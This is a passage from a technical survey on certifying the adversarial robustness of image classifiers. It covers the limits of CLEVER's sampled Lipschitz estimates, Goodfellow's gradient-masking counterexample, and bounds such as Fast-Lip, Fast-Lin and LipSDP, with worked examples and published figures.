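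The goodness-of-fit test doesn't close this gap. If the test fails to reject the curve, the 500 maxima don't clearly contradict it, but curves with other end-points might pass too. Suppose the gradient norms follow a distribution that suits the fit perfectly and ends at 1, except in one billionth of the ball, where the norm is 100. The probability that all 512,000 draws miss that region is 99.95%. If they do, the fit looks excellent, the estimated end-point is near 1, and the estimated radius is about 100 times too large.

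The sampled points also lie far from the image. For an MNIST image, the ball of radius 2.5 has about 1/10²³⁶ of the volume of the ball of radius 5. If the algorithm draws its points uniformly from the larger ball, as Weng and colleagues describe, it will in practice never draw one within 2.5 of the image. Untargeted attacks found adversarial examples at an average distance well below 2.5. If the network is steeper near the image than further out, the sampled maximum will be too low.

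### Scores larger than the distance to a known adversarial example

A CLEVER score is too high if an attack finds an adversarial example at a smaller distance. Weng and colleagues counted such cases on three ImageNet networks, using 100 test images and skipping misclassified ones. The table gives the share of images whose Euclidean score exceeded the distance at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded. In the table, the runner-up is the class with the highest probability after the true one.

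| Network | Least likely class as target | Random target | Runner-up as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |

The true failure rates may be higher, because the attack doesn't always find the closest adversarial example. Weng and colleagues found no violations when they compared the scores with the distances found by the iterative fast gradient sign method. But in the Euclidean norm on Inception-v3, those distances were 3.6 to 7.2 times those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the comparison could miss scores that were too high. They also found no violations in the maximum norm, where the scores were several times smaller than the attack distances.

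On Inception-v3, the goodness-of-fit test did not reject the reverse Weibull curve for any image, with any of the three kinds of target, yet up to a quarter of the scores were demonstrably too high. Passing the test therefore does not prove that a score is a valid lower bound. The averages can also mislead. With the least likely class as target, the average score was 0.524, below the average attack distance of 0.628, as it would be if the scores were valid lower bounds. Weng and colleagues say that the scores that were too high usually exceeded the correct limit by a fairly small amount. That is reassuring for a rough measure of robustness, but a certificate is invalid if it is too large by any amount.

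On the smaller networks, even some averages were too high. Weng and colleagues report 33 average Euclidean scores for targeted attacks, and five of them exceed the average distance of the Carlini–Wagner attack:

| Network | Target | Attack distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 |
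| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

Both averages in each row cover the same images, so the score must be too high for at least one image in every row. The ratio in the last row is 2.3, so the score there is probably too high for many images. That network also has the only excess in the maximum norm, with an average score of 0.014 for the runner-up class against 0.013 for the better attack.

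The failures in the last two rows can't be due to depth. These networks have only one hidden layer, like Hein and Andriushchenko's, and use softplus units, so a proven local bound was already available for them. On the CIFAR-10 network, changing the target from the least likely class to the runner-up reduced the attack distance from 1.123 to 0.262 but the score only from 0.620 to 0.599, leaving the score above the attack distance.

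The untargeted scores for the same networks were below the attack distances on average. Because an untargeted score is the smallest of the estimates for the rival classes, an overestimate for one class doesn't make the score too high if the estimate for another is low enough. The untargeted score is therefore more conservative, but it is still not a bound.

The MNIST network with bounded ReLU was also the main exception when Weng and colleagues varied the number of batches, since its score kept changing as they added more. This may be because a bounded unit has zero gradient once it reaches its upper limit. If more units are at their limits far from the image, most sampled gradients will be small and large ones will be rare.

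### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow showed that a CLEVER score can be badly wrong even for a function that meets all of the score's conditions. His example uses gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients uninformative without removing its adversarial examples.

Start with an ordinary, undefended network g. In front of it, place a function h that rounds every pixel up to the next multiple of 1/c:

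h(x) = ceil(c · x) / c.

With c = 255, brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.501 both become 128/255, or about 0.502. The graph of h is a staircase with 255 steps between 0 and 1. The combined classifier is f(x) = g(h(x)).

An image with 8 bits per pixel contains only multiples of 1/255, which h leaves unchanged. On such images f and g give identical answers, so any adversarial example for g in this format also fools f, at the same distance. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands exactly on one, so every sampled gradient of f is zero. CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant is therefore zero, the ratio of lead to constant has no upper limit, and the score equals its cap, R = 5.

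The function in this example has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is intended only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramp takes up a fraction p of each step, it must rise the full step within that fraction, so its slope is 1/p. The classifier then has a finite Lipschitz constant, up to 1/p times that of g. The theorem behind CLEVER now applies, and with the true constant it would give a tiny but correct radius.

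The more inputs a network has, the narrower the ramps must be to hide the gradient. Goodfellow gives the chance p of hitting a ramp for a single input. In his drawing, ramps fill a fifth of each step, so p = 1/5. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and the gradient is sure to vanish only if all of them are on flat parts of the staircase. The probability of that is 0.8⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁷⁶, so ramps as wide as those in the drawing would not hide the gradient.

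To fool a full run of CLEVER, all the pixel values in all the samples have to miss the ramps:

784 × 512,000 ≈ 401 million values.

If the ramps fill 2.5 parts in 100 billion of each step, the expected number of samples that land on a ramp is about 0.01, so the chance that any sample has a non-zero gradient is just under 1%. The slope on each ramp is 40 billion. In more than 99% of runs the score is 5, whereas attacks on the ordinary convolutional MNIST network needed an average distance of only 1.5. Ramps this narrow require exact arithmetic, because rounding on a real computer would turn them back into jumps. Still, they show that a finite Lipschitz constant is not enough to make the score reliable.

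A careful user would be suspicious of 500 batch maxima that all equal zero, and no curve can be fitted to them. Adding a smooth function with a very small slope to the lead would remove this warning sign, because the sampled gradient norms would then be small positive numbers. The score would still reach the cap.

Goodfellow's practical concern was that users wouldn't notice such failures. For example, a sigmoid unit's output levels off at both ends, where its gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have disappeared. CLEVER was supposed to avoid the problems of judging a network by attacks, but it shares this weakness with attacks that follow gradients.

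### The reply of 2018

Weng and colleagues responded in the paper that introduced the second-order score, and concluded that their results resolved Goodfellow's concerns. They answered in part that they always take gradients of the raw class scores, before the softmax, so a saturated softmax can't block them. This addresses the last step of the network, but Goodfellow was writing about sigmoid units in the network generally, and a saturated unit in a hidden layer blocks the gradient of the raw scores too.

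They also argue that random points spread over a wide ball will probably fall outside a patch of masked gradients around the image. That is reasonable for a small patch, but the staircase covers the whole input space. As described earlier, wide sampling also keeps the points away from the nearest adversarial examples.

Their main answer is to use a substitute gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. For each sampled point x, the program computes h(x) as usual and runs the network on the result. For the gradient, it leaves out h and uses the gradient of g at h(x). The justification is that such transformations usually change an image very little, so h(x) is close to x.

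Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet network, using 100 images and two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. When the target was the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with reduced colours and 0.115 with JPEG. Scores for the other targets also fell, by about a fifth to a quarter. The transformations no longer made the network look more robust, which is what the test was meant to check.

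The substitute gradient handles the plain staircase, provided the user knows the staircase is there. Weng and colleagues say they intend CLEVER for designers who know how their network processes its input. But the resulting score applies only to g, the network without the transformation. Reducing colours to 3 bits rounds every value down to a multiple of 32. If a pixel darkens from 32 to 31, a change of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, its rounded value drops from 32 to 0, a change of 0.125. This larger change exceeds the average score of 0.102. Even an exact Lipschitz constant for g would therefore not give a certified radius for the network that people use.

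Weng and colleagues don't discuss the version with ramps. It has a gradient almost everywhere, so software computes the gradient exactly, and there is no non-differentiable layer to show the user that a substitute is needed. They also treat Goodfellow's objection as applying when the evaluator can't see inside the network and has to estimate gradients from small changes in the output. His staircase argument holds even when the evaluator can see inside, because the exact gradients are zero too.

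Some networks mask their gradients without any special layer. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) studied a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. Its accuracy was 71% on unaltered images and 88.5% under the same one-step attack, so the attack apparently made the images easier to classify. Accuracy fell to zero under a many-step attack of the same size. A substitute gradient can't help with this network because there is no masking layer to replace, and knowing a network's design therefore isn't always enough to rule out masking. Gomes did not compute CLEVER scores, and CLEVER might not overrate networks of this kind, since Gomes found that they tend to have sharp slopes close to the image.

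Weng and colleagues accurately call CLEVER "a score of estimated lower bound". The original paper lists strong theoretical guarantees among the method's advantages, but those guarantees apply to the formula with the true local Lipschitz constant, which the algorithm doesn't compute.

### Sampling an average and sampling a maximum

Random samples can support a guarantee when the unknown quantity is an average. Randomized smoothing is the best-known example in this field. As Brau and colleagues explain, it turns any classifier into one that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote. The new classifier's certified radius grows with the winning class's share of the vote. Computing the true share is intractable, so the certifier estimates it from samples. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes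 a way to decide during sampling how many samples are needed.

Each vote for or against a class counts as 1 or 0, so the true share is an average of numbers in a known range. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of n independent draws is too high by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). If a class wins 9,000 of 10,000 votes, its true share is at least 88.1% with 99.9% confidence. This bound holds for any network and any number of pixels. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the majority vote, not the original network.

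No such inequality exists for a maximum without further assumptions. In the earlier example, the gradient norm was 100 in one billionth of the ball and at most 1 elsewhere. That region raises the average norm by only about 0.0000001 but the maximum from 1 to 100.

The samples do limit the volume of the region that is steeper than anything observed. If that region filled a share ε of the ball, all n draws would miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 512,000 draws, one can say with 99% confidence that at most nine millionths of the ball is steeper than the steepest sample. Control engineers call this kind of reasoning the scenario approach. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes the approach's guarantees as high-confidence bounds on the probability that a condition fails. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), these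 guarantees remain probabilistic even if the system is deterministic. For the ball around an MNIST image, everything within half the radius of the center takes up far less than nine millionths of the volume.

Going from samples to a true maximum requires a limit on how much the function can change between them. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) uses such a result for random search. If a function on a region with d inputs has Lipschitz constant k, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best of n random values falls short of the true maximum by at most

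k · diameter · (ln(1/δ) / n)^(1/d).

For CLEVER, the function to maximise is the gradient norm. With 512,000 draws, 784 inputs and 99% confidence, the last factor is about 0.985. Even without sampling, the norm can vary by at most k times the diameter across the ball, so sampling half a million gradients tightens that limit by only 1.5%. Halving the limit would take about 5 × 10²³⁶ draws. The formula doesn't apply to a ReLU network, because the gradient jumps between linear regions and its norm generally has no finite k.

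Other results of this kind also assume smoothness. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the chance that an estimate from n samples misses the Lipschitz constant by more than a chosen tolerance, but it requires a function with continuous second derivatives, which again excludes ReLU networks. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives a guarantee for every point in a region, with two error terms. The statistical term shrinks as the sample grows, while the other covers the space between samples and is proportional to an assumed Lipschitz constant. Using this approach for CLEVER would be circular unless the constant came from another source, because CLEVER is itself meant to estimate a Lipschitz constant.

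### Sampled estimates since CLEVER

Later methods have made sampling more accurate. Nazarov and colleagues divide the input space into boxes and draw more points from boxes where the gradients have been large or variable. Their estimate converges to the true constant as the number of samples grows, but with any finite number of samples, any error is an underestimate. On ReLU networks small enough for an exact solver, the estimate was close to the exact values. Within 60 seconds, the method handled networks with 704 hidden units, compared with 192 for the exact solver.

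On one larger network trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was at least 356% higher than the sampled estimate. Nazarov and colleagues take this to mean that the upper bound is very loose. That probably explains much of the gap, but the network's exact constant is unknown, so the sampled estimate may also be too low.

Others keep the reverse Weibull fit and add a safety margin. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* adds enough standard errors to the estimated end-point that the result should exceed the true constant with a stated probability, but it states that this probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples per batch. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei, 2025) uses the same margin to show that the trajectories of a large network of oscillators converge. It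 adds 1.28 standard errors for 90% confidence and 4.26 for 99.999%.

The allowance covers random error in fitting the right type of curve, but not the possibility that the curve is the wrong type or that the sample misses the steepest region. If the goodness-of-fit test rejects the curve, Zaker and colleagues collect more data or change the distance between sampled points and try again, which gives a poor fit several chances to pass by luck. They also assume that the system has a finite Lipschitz constant, that measurement noise has a known limit and varies smoothly, and that scaling the system's state and inputs scales its response by the same factor. They claim full certainty only when the system's Lipschitz constant is given, and they have no comparable proof for their estimate from a finite sample.

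Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that data can't provide an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant unless every point has been sampled. Despite the title, Keslin constructs a lower confidence bound, for simulations with normally distributed noise, and proves that it converges to the true constant as more points are sampled. The proof assumes a closed and bounded region, noise within fixed limits, independently drawn points and more than three repetitions at each point.

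Keslin suggests that users who want an overestimate can raise α, the error rate they are willing to accept. This makes the computed value larger, but the guarantee is still only that the value exceeds the true constant with a probability of at most α. A robustness certificate needs a minimum for that probability.

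## Fast-Lip and a comparison of bounds on the same networks

A random sample can miss the steepest part of a ball, so a certificate needs an upper bound on every gradient in the ball. Weng, Zhang and colleagues, including several of CLEVER's designers, developed two algorithms that compute certified radii for deep ReLU networks in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Fast-Lip bounds the local cross-Lipschitz constant, and Fast-Lin bounds the lead itself without using a Lipschitz constant.

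### How Fast-Lip bounds a gradient

The gradient of a ReLU network depends on the input only through the activation pattern. A small ball around an image usually leaves much of that pattern fixed, and Fast-Lip makes use of this as follows:

1. Choose a radius R and find a lower and an upper bound on the input to every unit over the whole ball.
2. Sort the units. If the lower bound is at least zero, the unit is always on. If the upper bound is at most zero, it is always off. Otherwise it is undecided.
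3. For each entry of the gradient of the lead, find the smallest and largest values that the undecided units allow.
4. Keep the larger of the two in absolute value for each entry, and take the dual norm of the resulting vector. Call it K.
5. Report the smaller of g(x)/K and R, where g(x) is the lead at the image.

In the first layer, a unit's input can change by at most R times the dual norm of its weight vector. For later layers, Fast-Lip takes the ranges from Fast-Lin.

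In a two-layer network, let w_rk be the weight from input k to hidden unit r, and a_r the weight from that unit to the lead. Entry k of the gradient is then

Σ a_r w_rk over the units that are always on + Σ s_r a_r w_rk over the undecided units,

where each s_r is 0 or 1. The first sum is constant throughout the ball. The second is largest when only the units with a positive product a_r w_rk are on, and smallest when only those with a negative product are on. Finding both extremes takes one pass through the units, whereas trying every pattern would take 2ⁿ steps for n undecided units.

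### A two-layer example

Take the point (1, 1), a ball of radius 0.5 in the maximum norm, and a lead that is the weighted sum of four ReLU units:

| Input to the unit | Range over the ball | Status | Weight to the lead | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 to 3 | always on | 1 | (1, 1) |
| x₁ − x₂ − 2 | −3 to −1 | always off | 3 | (0, 0) |
| 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 | −1.5 to 1.5 | undecided | 1 | (0, 0) or (2, −1) |
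| x₂ − x₁ | −1 to 1 | undecided | 1 | (0, 0) or (−1, 1) |

The lead at (1, 1) is 2. The first entry of the gradient lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 + 2 = 3, and the second between 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum norm, so K = 3 + 2 = 5 and the certified radius is 2/5 = 0.4.

The first layer of the same network has a norm of 3 and the second a norm of 6, so the product bound is 18, which gives a radius of only 0.11. The true distance is 1, since the lead stays positive until the input reaches (0, 0), where the classes tie.

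Fast-Lip loses some accuracy by treating the two entries separately. The first entry reaches 3 only if the third unit is on and the fourth is off, and the second reaches 2 only if the third is off and the fourth is on, so no single pattern does both. The largest sum norm under any one pattern is 3, which would give a radius of 0.67.

### More layers

For deeper networks, Fast-Lip repeats the two-layer step. The first step gives a range for the slope of each second-layer unit's input with respect to each pixel. Fast-Lip extends the range of any undecided unit to include zero, then multiplies the ranges by the next layer's weights and adds them up.

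These ranges don't record which slopes depend on the same unit. Suppose one undecided first-layer unit feeds two second-layer units that are always on, each with weight 1, and the lead is the difference between those two. The contributions cancel, so the true slope is zero, but Fast-Lip computes a separate range from 0 to 1 for each and gets a range from −1 to 1 for their difference. Computing from the output back to the input removes the error in this example, and Weng and colleagues recommend that order because a classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs. However, that order produces the same error in the mirrored example, where the undecided unit is in the later layer.

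Errors in the unit ranges also accumulate, because wider ranges leave more units undecided, which widens the ranges in the next layer. Weng and colleagues found that many units in the last few layers of a deep network are likely to be undecided, which makes Fast-Lip too pessimistic there.

### Fast-Lin

Fast-Lin encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. If the unit's input y lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

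u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

Units that are always on or always off need no approximation. Fast-Lin works backwards from the lead, replacing each undecided unit with its lower line where a smaller output would reduce the lead, and with its upper line where a larger output would. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true lead, and its minimum over a ball has a simple formula. A positive minimum certifies the ball, and a binary search finds the largest such ball. Because the two lines are parallel, the upper and lower bounds share most of their calculation. Wong and Kolter had derived the same layer-by-layer procedure from the theory of linear programming.

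In the example, both undecided units have ranges centred on zero, so their lines have slope 1/2. The lead is then at least 1.5x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is 2 at the point (1, 1) and at least 2 − 2.5R within a distance R. Fast-Lin therefore certifies a radius of 0.8, twice that of Fast-Lip. It accounts for the undecided units' dependence on the same inputs, and it doesn't assume that the lead falls at the steepest possible rate over the whole distance.

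### Small networks with a known answer

Weng and colleagues compared these methods on fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 100 test images for each network, skipped misclassified ones, and picked a random wrong class as the target for each image. For very small networks, they could also compute the exact minimum distortion in the maximum norm with Reluplex, a solver that splits undecided units into on and off cases. These are the average distances for two MNIST networks:

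| Method | What it gives | 2 layers of 20 units | 3 layers of 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | upper bound | 0.0806 | 0.0811 |
| Reluplex | exact distance | 0.0777 | 0.0682 |
| CLEVER | estimate | 0.0428 | 0.0385 |
| Linear programming | certified radius | 0.0319 | 0.0246 |
| Fast-Lin | certified radius | 0.0309 | 0.0229 |
| Fast-Lip | certified radius | 0.0270 | 0.0142 |

On the two-layer network, the exact distance is 2.5 times the Fast-Lin radius and 2.9 times the Fast-Lip radius. With a third layer, these factors rise to 3.0 and 4.8. The attack's overestimate of the exact distance also grows, from 4% to 19%. On larger networks, where the exact distance is not available, part of the gap between certificates and attacks may therefore come from the attacks.

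The linear programming method solves an optimisation problem for every unit in the network, using the tightest linear constraints on each ReLU separately. In the maximum norm, it improves on Fast-Lin by only 3% and 7%. The difference is larger in the Euclidean norm. On the two-layer network, it certifies an average radius of 0.918, compared with 0.628 for Fast-Lin. This certified average exceeds CLEVER's estimate of 0.843, so CLEVER's estimate was too low for at least some of those images.

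Reluplex, the exact method, quickly becomes impractical as layers are added. It took an average of 38 seconds per image on the two-layer network and 11.6 hours on the three-layer one. Fast-Lip and Fast-Lin took 3 to 6 milliseconds on both.

### Larger networks

Reluplex couldn't handle the larger networks, so the attack is the only check on how far the certified radii fall short. For MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, the averages were:

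| Layers | Norm | Product bound | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Euclidean | 0.402 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 1.88 |
| 3 | Euclidean | 0.102 | 0.270 | 0.439 | 2.04 |
| 4 | Euclidean | 0.177 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 1.89 |
| 2 | maximum | 0.00263 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.129 |
| 3 | maximum | 0.00007 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.148 |
| 4 | maximum | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.130 |
| 2 | sum | 0.360 | 5.10 | 3.88 | 17.3 |
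| 3 | sum | 0.011 | 2.26 | 2.60 | 17.8 |
| 4 | sum | 0.002 | 0.73 | 1.58 | 17.2 |

The attack distances barely change with depth, but the Fast-Lip radius shrinks by a factor of about nine between two and four layers in the Euclidean and maximum norms. Most of that decline must therefore come from the method rather than from the deeper networks being more fragile.

For two layers in the sum norm, Fast-Lip has the largest certified radius in the table, and it also exceeds a linear programming bound of 4.47. This is probably because the dual of the sum norm is the maximum norm, so K is the largest entry and treating the entries separately does not loosen the bound.

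These radii cover only misclassification into one randomly chosen class. A full certificate has to cover every incorrect class, so its radius is smaller. On the three-layer network, the average Euclidean radius against all classes was 0.354 for Fast-Lin, 0.218 for Fast-Lip and 0.065 for the product bound, while the attack needed a perturbation of 1.11.

The radii are much less useful on CIFAR-10. For networks of five to seven layers in the maximum norm, the average Fast-Lin radius was between 0.0009 and 0.0017, and the average Fast-Lip radius was at most 0.0003. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, all of these averages are smaller than one 8-bit step (0.0039). The attacks succeeded at about 0.02, or five to six steps.

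The training method affected the radii more than the choice between Fast-Lip and Fast-Lin did. Weng and colleagues trained the three-layer MNIST network on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3 in the maximum norm. The average Fast-Lip radius rose from 0.012 to 0.116 and the Fast-Lin radius from 0.022 to 0.173, while test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.3%. They describe the Fast-Lin radii as close to the intended 0.3, although 0.173 is little more than half of that. Defensive distillation only about doubled the radii.

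### Why the norm matters so much

With two layers, the attack distance is about 5 times the product-bound radius in the Euclidean norm and 49 times in the maximum norm. The factors are about 20 and 2,100 with three layers, and about 11 and 13,000 with four, though the 13,000 is rough because the published radius has only one significant digit. The product bound is therefore roughly 10 times looser in the maximum norm than in the Euclidean norm with two layers, 100 times looser with three and 1,000 times looser with four.

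A layer's norm under the maximum norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. Each row belongs to one unit, and the perturbation that raises that unit's input most has to match the signs of its weights. Consider a layer that outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs:

x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

If each input can change by up to 1, either output can change by up to 2, so the layer's norm is 2. The two outputs can't both change by 2 at once, because raising the sum by 2 requires the input change (1, 1), which leaves the difference unchanged, while raising the difference by 2 requires (1, −1).

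Applying this layer twice gives 2x₁ and 2x₂, so the true constant of the pair is 2 in every norm. In the maximum norm, the product bound is 2 × 2 = 4, which would be reached only if both outputs of the first layer could reach their extremes together. In the Euclidean norm, each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound equals the true constant of 2. Ten such pairs in sequence have a true constant of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but a maximum-norm product bound of 4¹⁰, more than a million.

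The effect grows with the width of the layers. For a square matrix of 1,024 rows with independent normally distributed weights, the matrix norm induced by the maximum norm is typically 13 to 14 times the spectral norm. Trained weights aren't independent, but the tenfold increase per layer in Weng and colleagues' results is similar. The sum norm has the same problem, because the matrix norm it induces is the largest sum of absolute weights in a column. Under the sum norm, the attack distance for the four-layer network is about 9,400 times the product-bound radius.

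### When the product bound beats Fast-Lip

On the four-layer MNIST network, the product bound gives a Euclidean radius of 0.177, compared with 0.065 from Fast-Lip. When the target is the least likely class, the product bound gives 0.237, which is larger than even Fast-Lin's 0.207. The product bound also gives a larger radius than Fast-Lip on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network (0.0108 compared with 0.0033), but a smaller one on the five-layer and seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks. Weng and colleagues write that Fast-Lip outperforms the product bound because it is local, but it does not outperform it on the four-layer MNIST and six-layer CIFAR-10 networks.

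Fast-Lip computes only an upper bound on the local constant, so its result can exceed the product bound, as Hein and Andriushchenko's formula did for a very large ball. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and weights of 1 or −1 chosen at random, and the ball is so large that every unit is undecided. About half of the products for each gradient entry are positive, so Fast-Lip bounds each entry at about 512. A vector of 784 such entries has Euclidean length 28 × 512, or about 14,300. The product bound is only about 60 × 32 = 1,920, because the spectral norm accounts for the cancellation between positive and negative weights.

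This reversal can't happen in the maximum or sum norm if both methods use the same final layer. Fast-Lip's bound on a gradient entry is at most the sum, over all paths through the network, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. In those two norms, the layer norms also depend only on absolute weights, and their product is at least as large as the bound these sums give. Weng and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, since both exceptions are in the Euclidean norm.

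The product bound also doesn't always weaken as networks get deeper. Its Euclidean radius is larger for four layers than for three and, on CIFAR-10, for six layers than for five. Weng and colleagues trained each network separately and chose its learning rate and weight decay by validation accuracy, so the deeper networks may have smaller layer norms. Both certificates are sound, so a user can take the larger radius for each image. The layer norms need to be computed only once per network.

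### Local bounds for AlexNet

Weng and colleagues' networks had no convolutional layers and at most about 12,000 units. Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, returned to AlexNet with a simpler local method. Working one layer at a time, they find the units that no perturbation of the permitted size can switch on and remove those units' rows from the weight matrix. The spectral norm of the remaining matrix bounds how far the layer's output can move, which sets the size of the perturbation for the next layer. They refine this method by dividing the perturbation into stages and averaging the norms, because fewer units can switch on while the perturbation is small.

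For large perturbations, few units are certain to stay off, so the bound approaches the product bound. Computing one value for AlexNet took 72 minutes.

Avant and Morgansen's 2021 follow-up paper reduced this to 16 seconds on the same model of graphics card. Its method also scales down the rows of units that are off at the image but could switch on. If a unit's input is −1 at the image and can rise to at most 0.5, its output can change by 0.5 while its input changes by 1.5, so its row is multiplied by a third. This works because the method only has to bound changes between the image, at the centre of the ball, and other points in the ball. The local Lipschitz constant covers every pair of points in the ball and can be larger, but certifying the image doesn't require the other pairs.

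The local method raised the certified radius about 100-fold on one MNIST image, from 0.00051 to 0.052, and 11-fold on one CIFAR-10 image, from 0.00039 to 0.0042. Avant and Morgansen describe their certified radii for AlexNet and VGG-16 as the largest known for such networks. But they computed the spectral norms by power iteration, so the radii are not strictly proven. They checked the iteration's accuracy on layers small enough for an exact calculation.

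The method still multiplies one norm per layer, so it keeps the looseness that arises between layers. Avant and Morgansen expected this to make the result overly conservative, especially for deep networks. Measured slopes suggest that the bound could be much tighter. Zou and colleagues compared the product bound of 2,510 for their copy of AlexNet with numerical estimates of local Lipschitz constants. The largest estimate was 1.44, which is not an upper bound. The estimates were generally higher for photographs of tench, a fish, than for random noise, so noise would be a poor test of how steep the network is near real images.

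AlexNet's figures also vary widely between trained copies and calculations. Avant and Morgansen ran the greedy version of SeqLip on their copy and obtained 174 million, about 32 times the 5.45 million that Scaman and Virmaux had reported.

Linear relaxation, the approach behind Fast-Lin, is now standard in neural network verifiers. One of them, α,β-CROWN, has repeatedly won the field's annual competition. It adjusts the slopes of the relaxation's lines to tighten the bound. If the bound is still too loose, it splits undecided units into on and off cases and bounds each case separately. Splitting can eventually determine whether a network is robust when a single set of lines can't, but the number of cases can double with each split.

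### How hard it is to get close

Finding the minimum adversarial distortion of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard. Theorem 3.1 of Weng and colleagues' paper shows that approximating it in the sum norm is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than about ln n for every network with n units, so a fast algorithm cannot guarantee a certified radius within, say, a factor of two of the true distance. For 1,000 units, ln n is about 6.9.

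The proof turns the set cover problem into a network. Set cover asks for the smallest number of sets in a given collection that together contain all n elements. The network has one input per set, which starts at zero and is raised to 1 to choose that set. One hidden unit per element checks whether a chosen set contains it, and the output changes sign only when the chosen sets cover every element. The sum norm of the perturbation is the number of chosen sets, so the minimum distortion is the size of the smallest cover. Approximating this size to within a factor better than about ln n was already known to be NP-hard.

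An attacker could try to cheat by changing many inputs slightly. The full construction prevents this by counting an input as chosen only if it rises above 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. This threshold and the maxima and minima in the later layers require extra units. Counting these units may reduce the constant in front of ln n, but the growth remains logarithmic.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't conflict with Fast-Lin coming within a factor of three on average for the small MNIST networks. Those results also used the maximum norm, which the theorem doesn't cover.

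Corollary 3.2 of the same paper extends this result to algorithms slower than polynomial time. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm with a running time up to roughly 2 to the power n^c, for some fixed c between 0 and 1, can achieve this factor. The corollary lost its support when the hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. Theorem 3.1 still stands because it assumes only that P differs from NP.

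The corollary has lost its support but could still be true. According to Aaronson (2026), the algorithm behind the refutation solves 3-SAT in roughly exp(n/√(log n)) time. For large n, this is still longer than 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The weaker hypothesis that 3-SAT requires at least 2^(n^c) time for some such c is therefore consistent with the new algorithm, and it should be enough to prove a similar corollary.

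## Semidefinite and exact computation of Lipschitz constants

A certified radius can be small because the method overestimates the Lipschitz constant or because the network is steep near the image. Comparing certificates with attacks doesn't distinguish between these causes. That requires a much tighter bound or the exact constant, which researchers have computed for small networks.

### One quadratic constraint per unit

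Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which bounds the global Euclidean constant of several layers at once instead of multiplying one norm per layer. It relies on the fact that the slope of ReLU, tanh or a sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1. Feed two different inputs to the network. If the input to hidden unit i differs by dᵢ between them, the unit's output differs by some eᵢ between 0 and dᵢ, so

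eᵢ · (dᵢ − eᵢ) ≥ 0.

Take a network with one hidden layer, with weights W₀ into the hidden units and W₁ out of them. If the two inputs differ by Δ, then d = W₀Δ, and the network's outputs differ by W₁e. LipSDP looks for a number ρ and non-negative weights λᵢ, one per hidden unit, such that

‖W₁e‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ eᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δ‖²

for all vectors Δ and e, even those the network can't produce. For differences the network can produce, the sum is never negative, so dropping it leaves ‖W₁e‖² ≤ ρ‖Δ‖². The square root of ρ is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

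Everything in this condition is quadratic in Δ and e, so it amounts to requiring that one matrix be negative semidefinite, which means that its quadratic form is never positive. If T is the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ and I the identity matrix, the blocks of this matrix are

top row: −ρI and W₀ᵀT
bottom row: TW₀ and W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T.

The matrix entries depend linearly on ρ and T, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose global minimum a solver can find. Deeper networks need one larger matrix that contains all the layers.

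The network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a product bound of 2 and a true constant of 1. If x changes by d, the inputs to the two units change by d and −d. With both weights set to 1, the left side of the condition is

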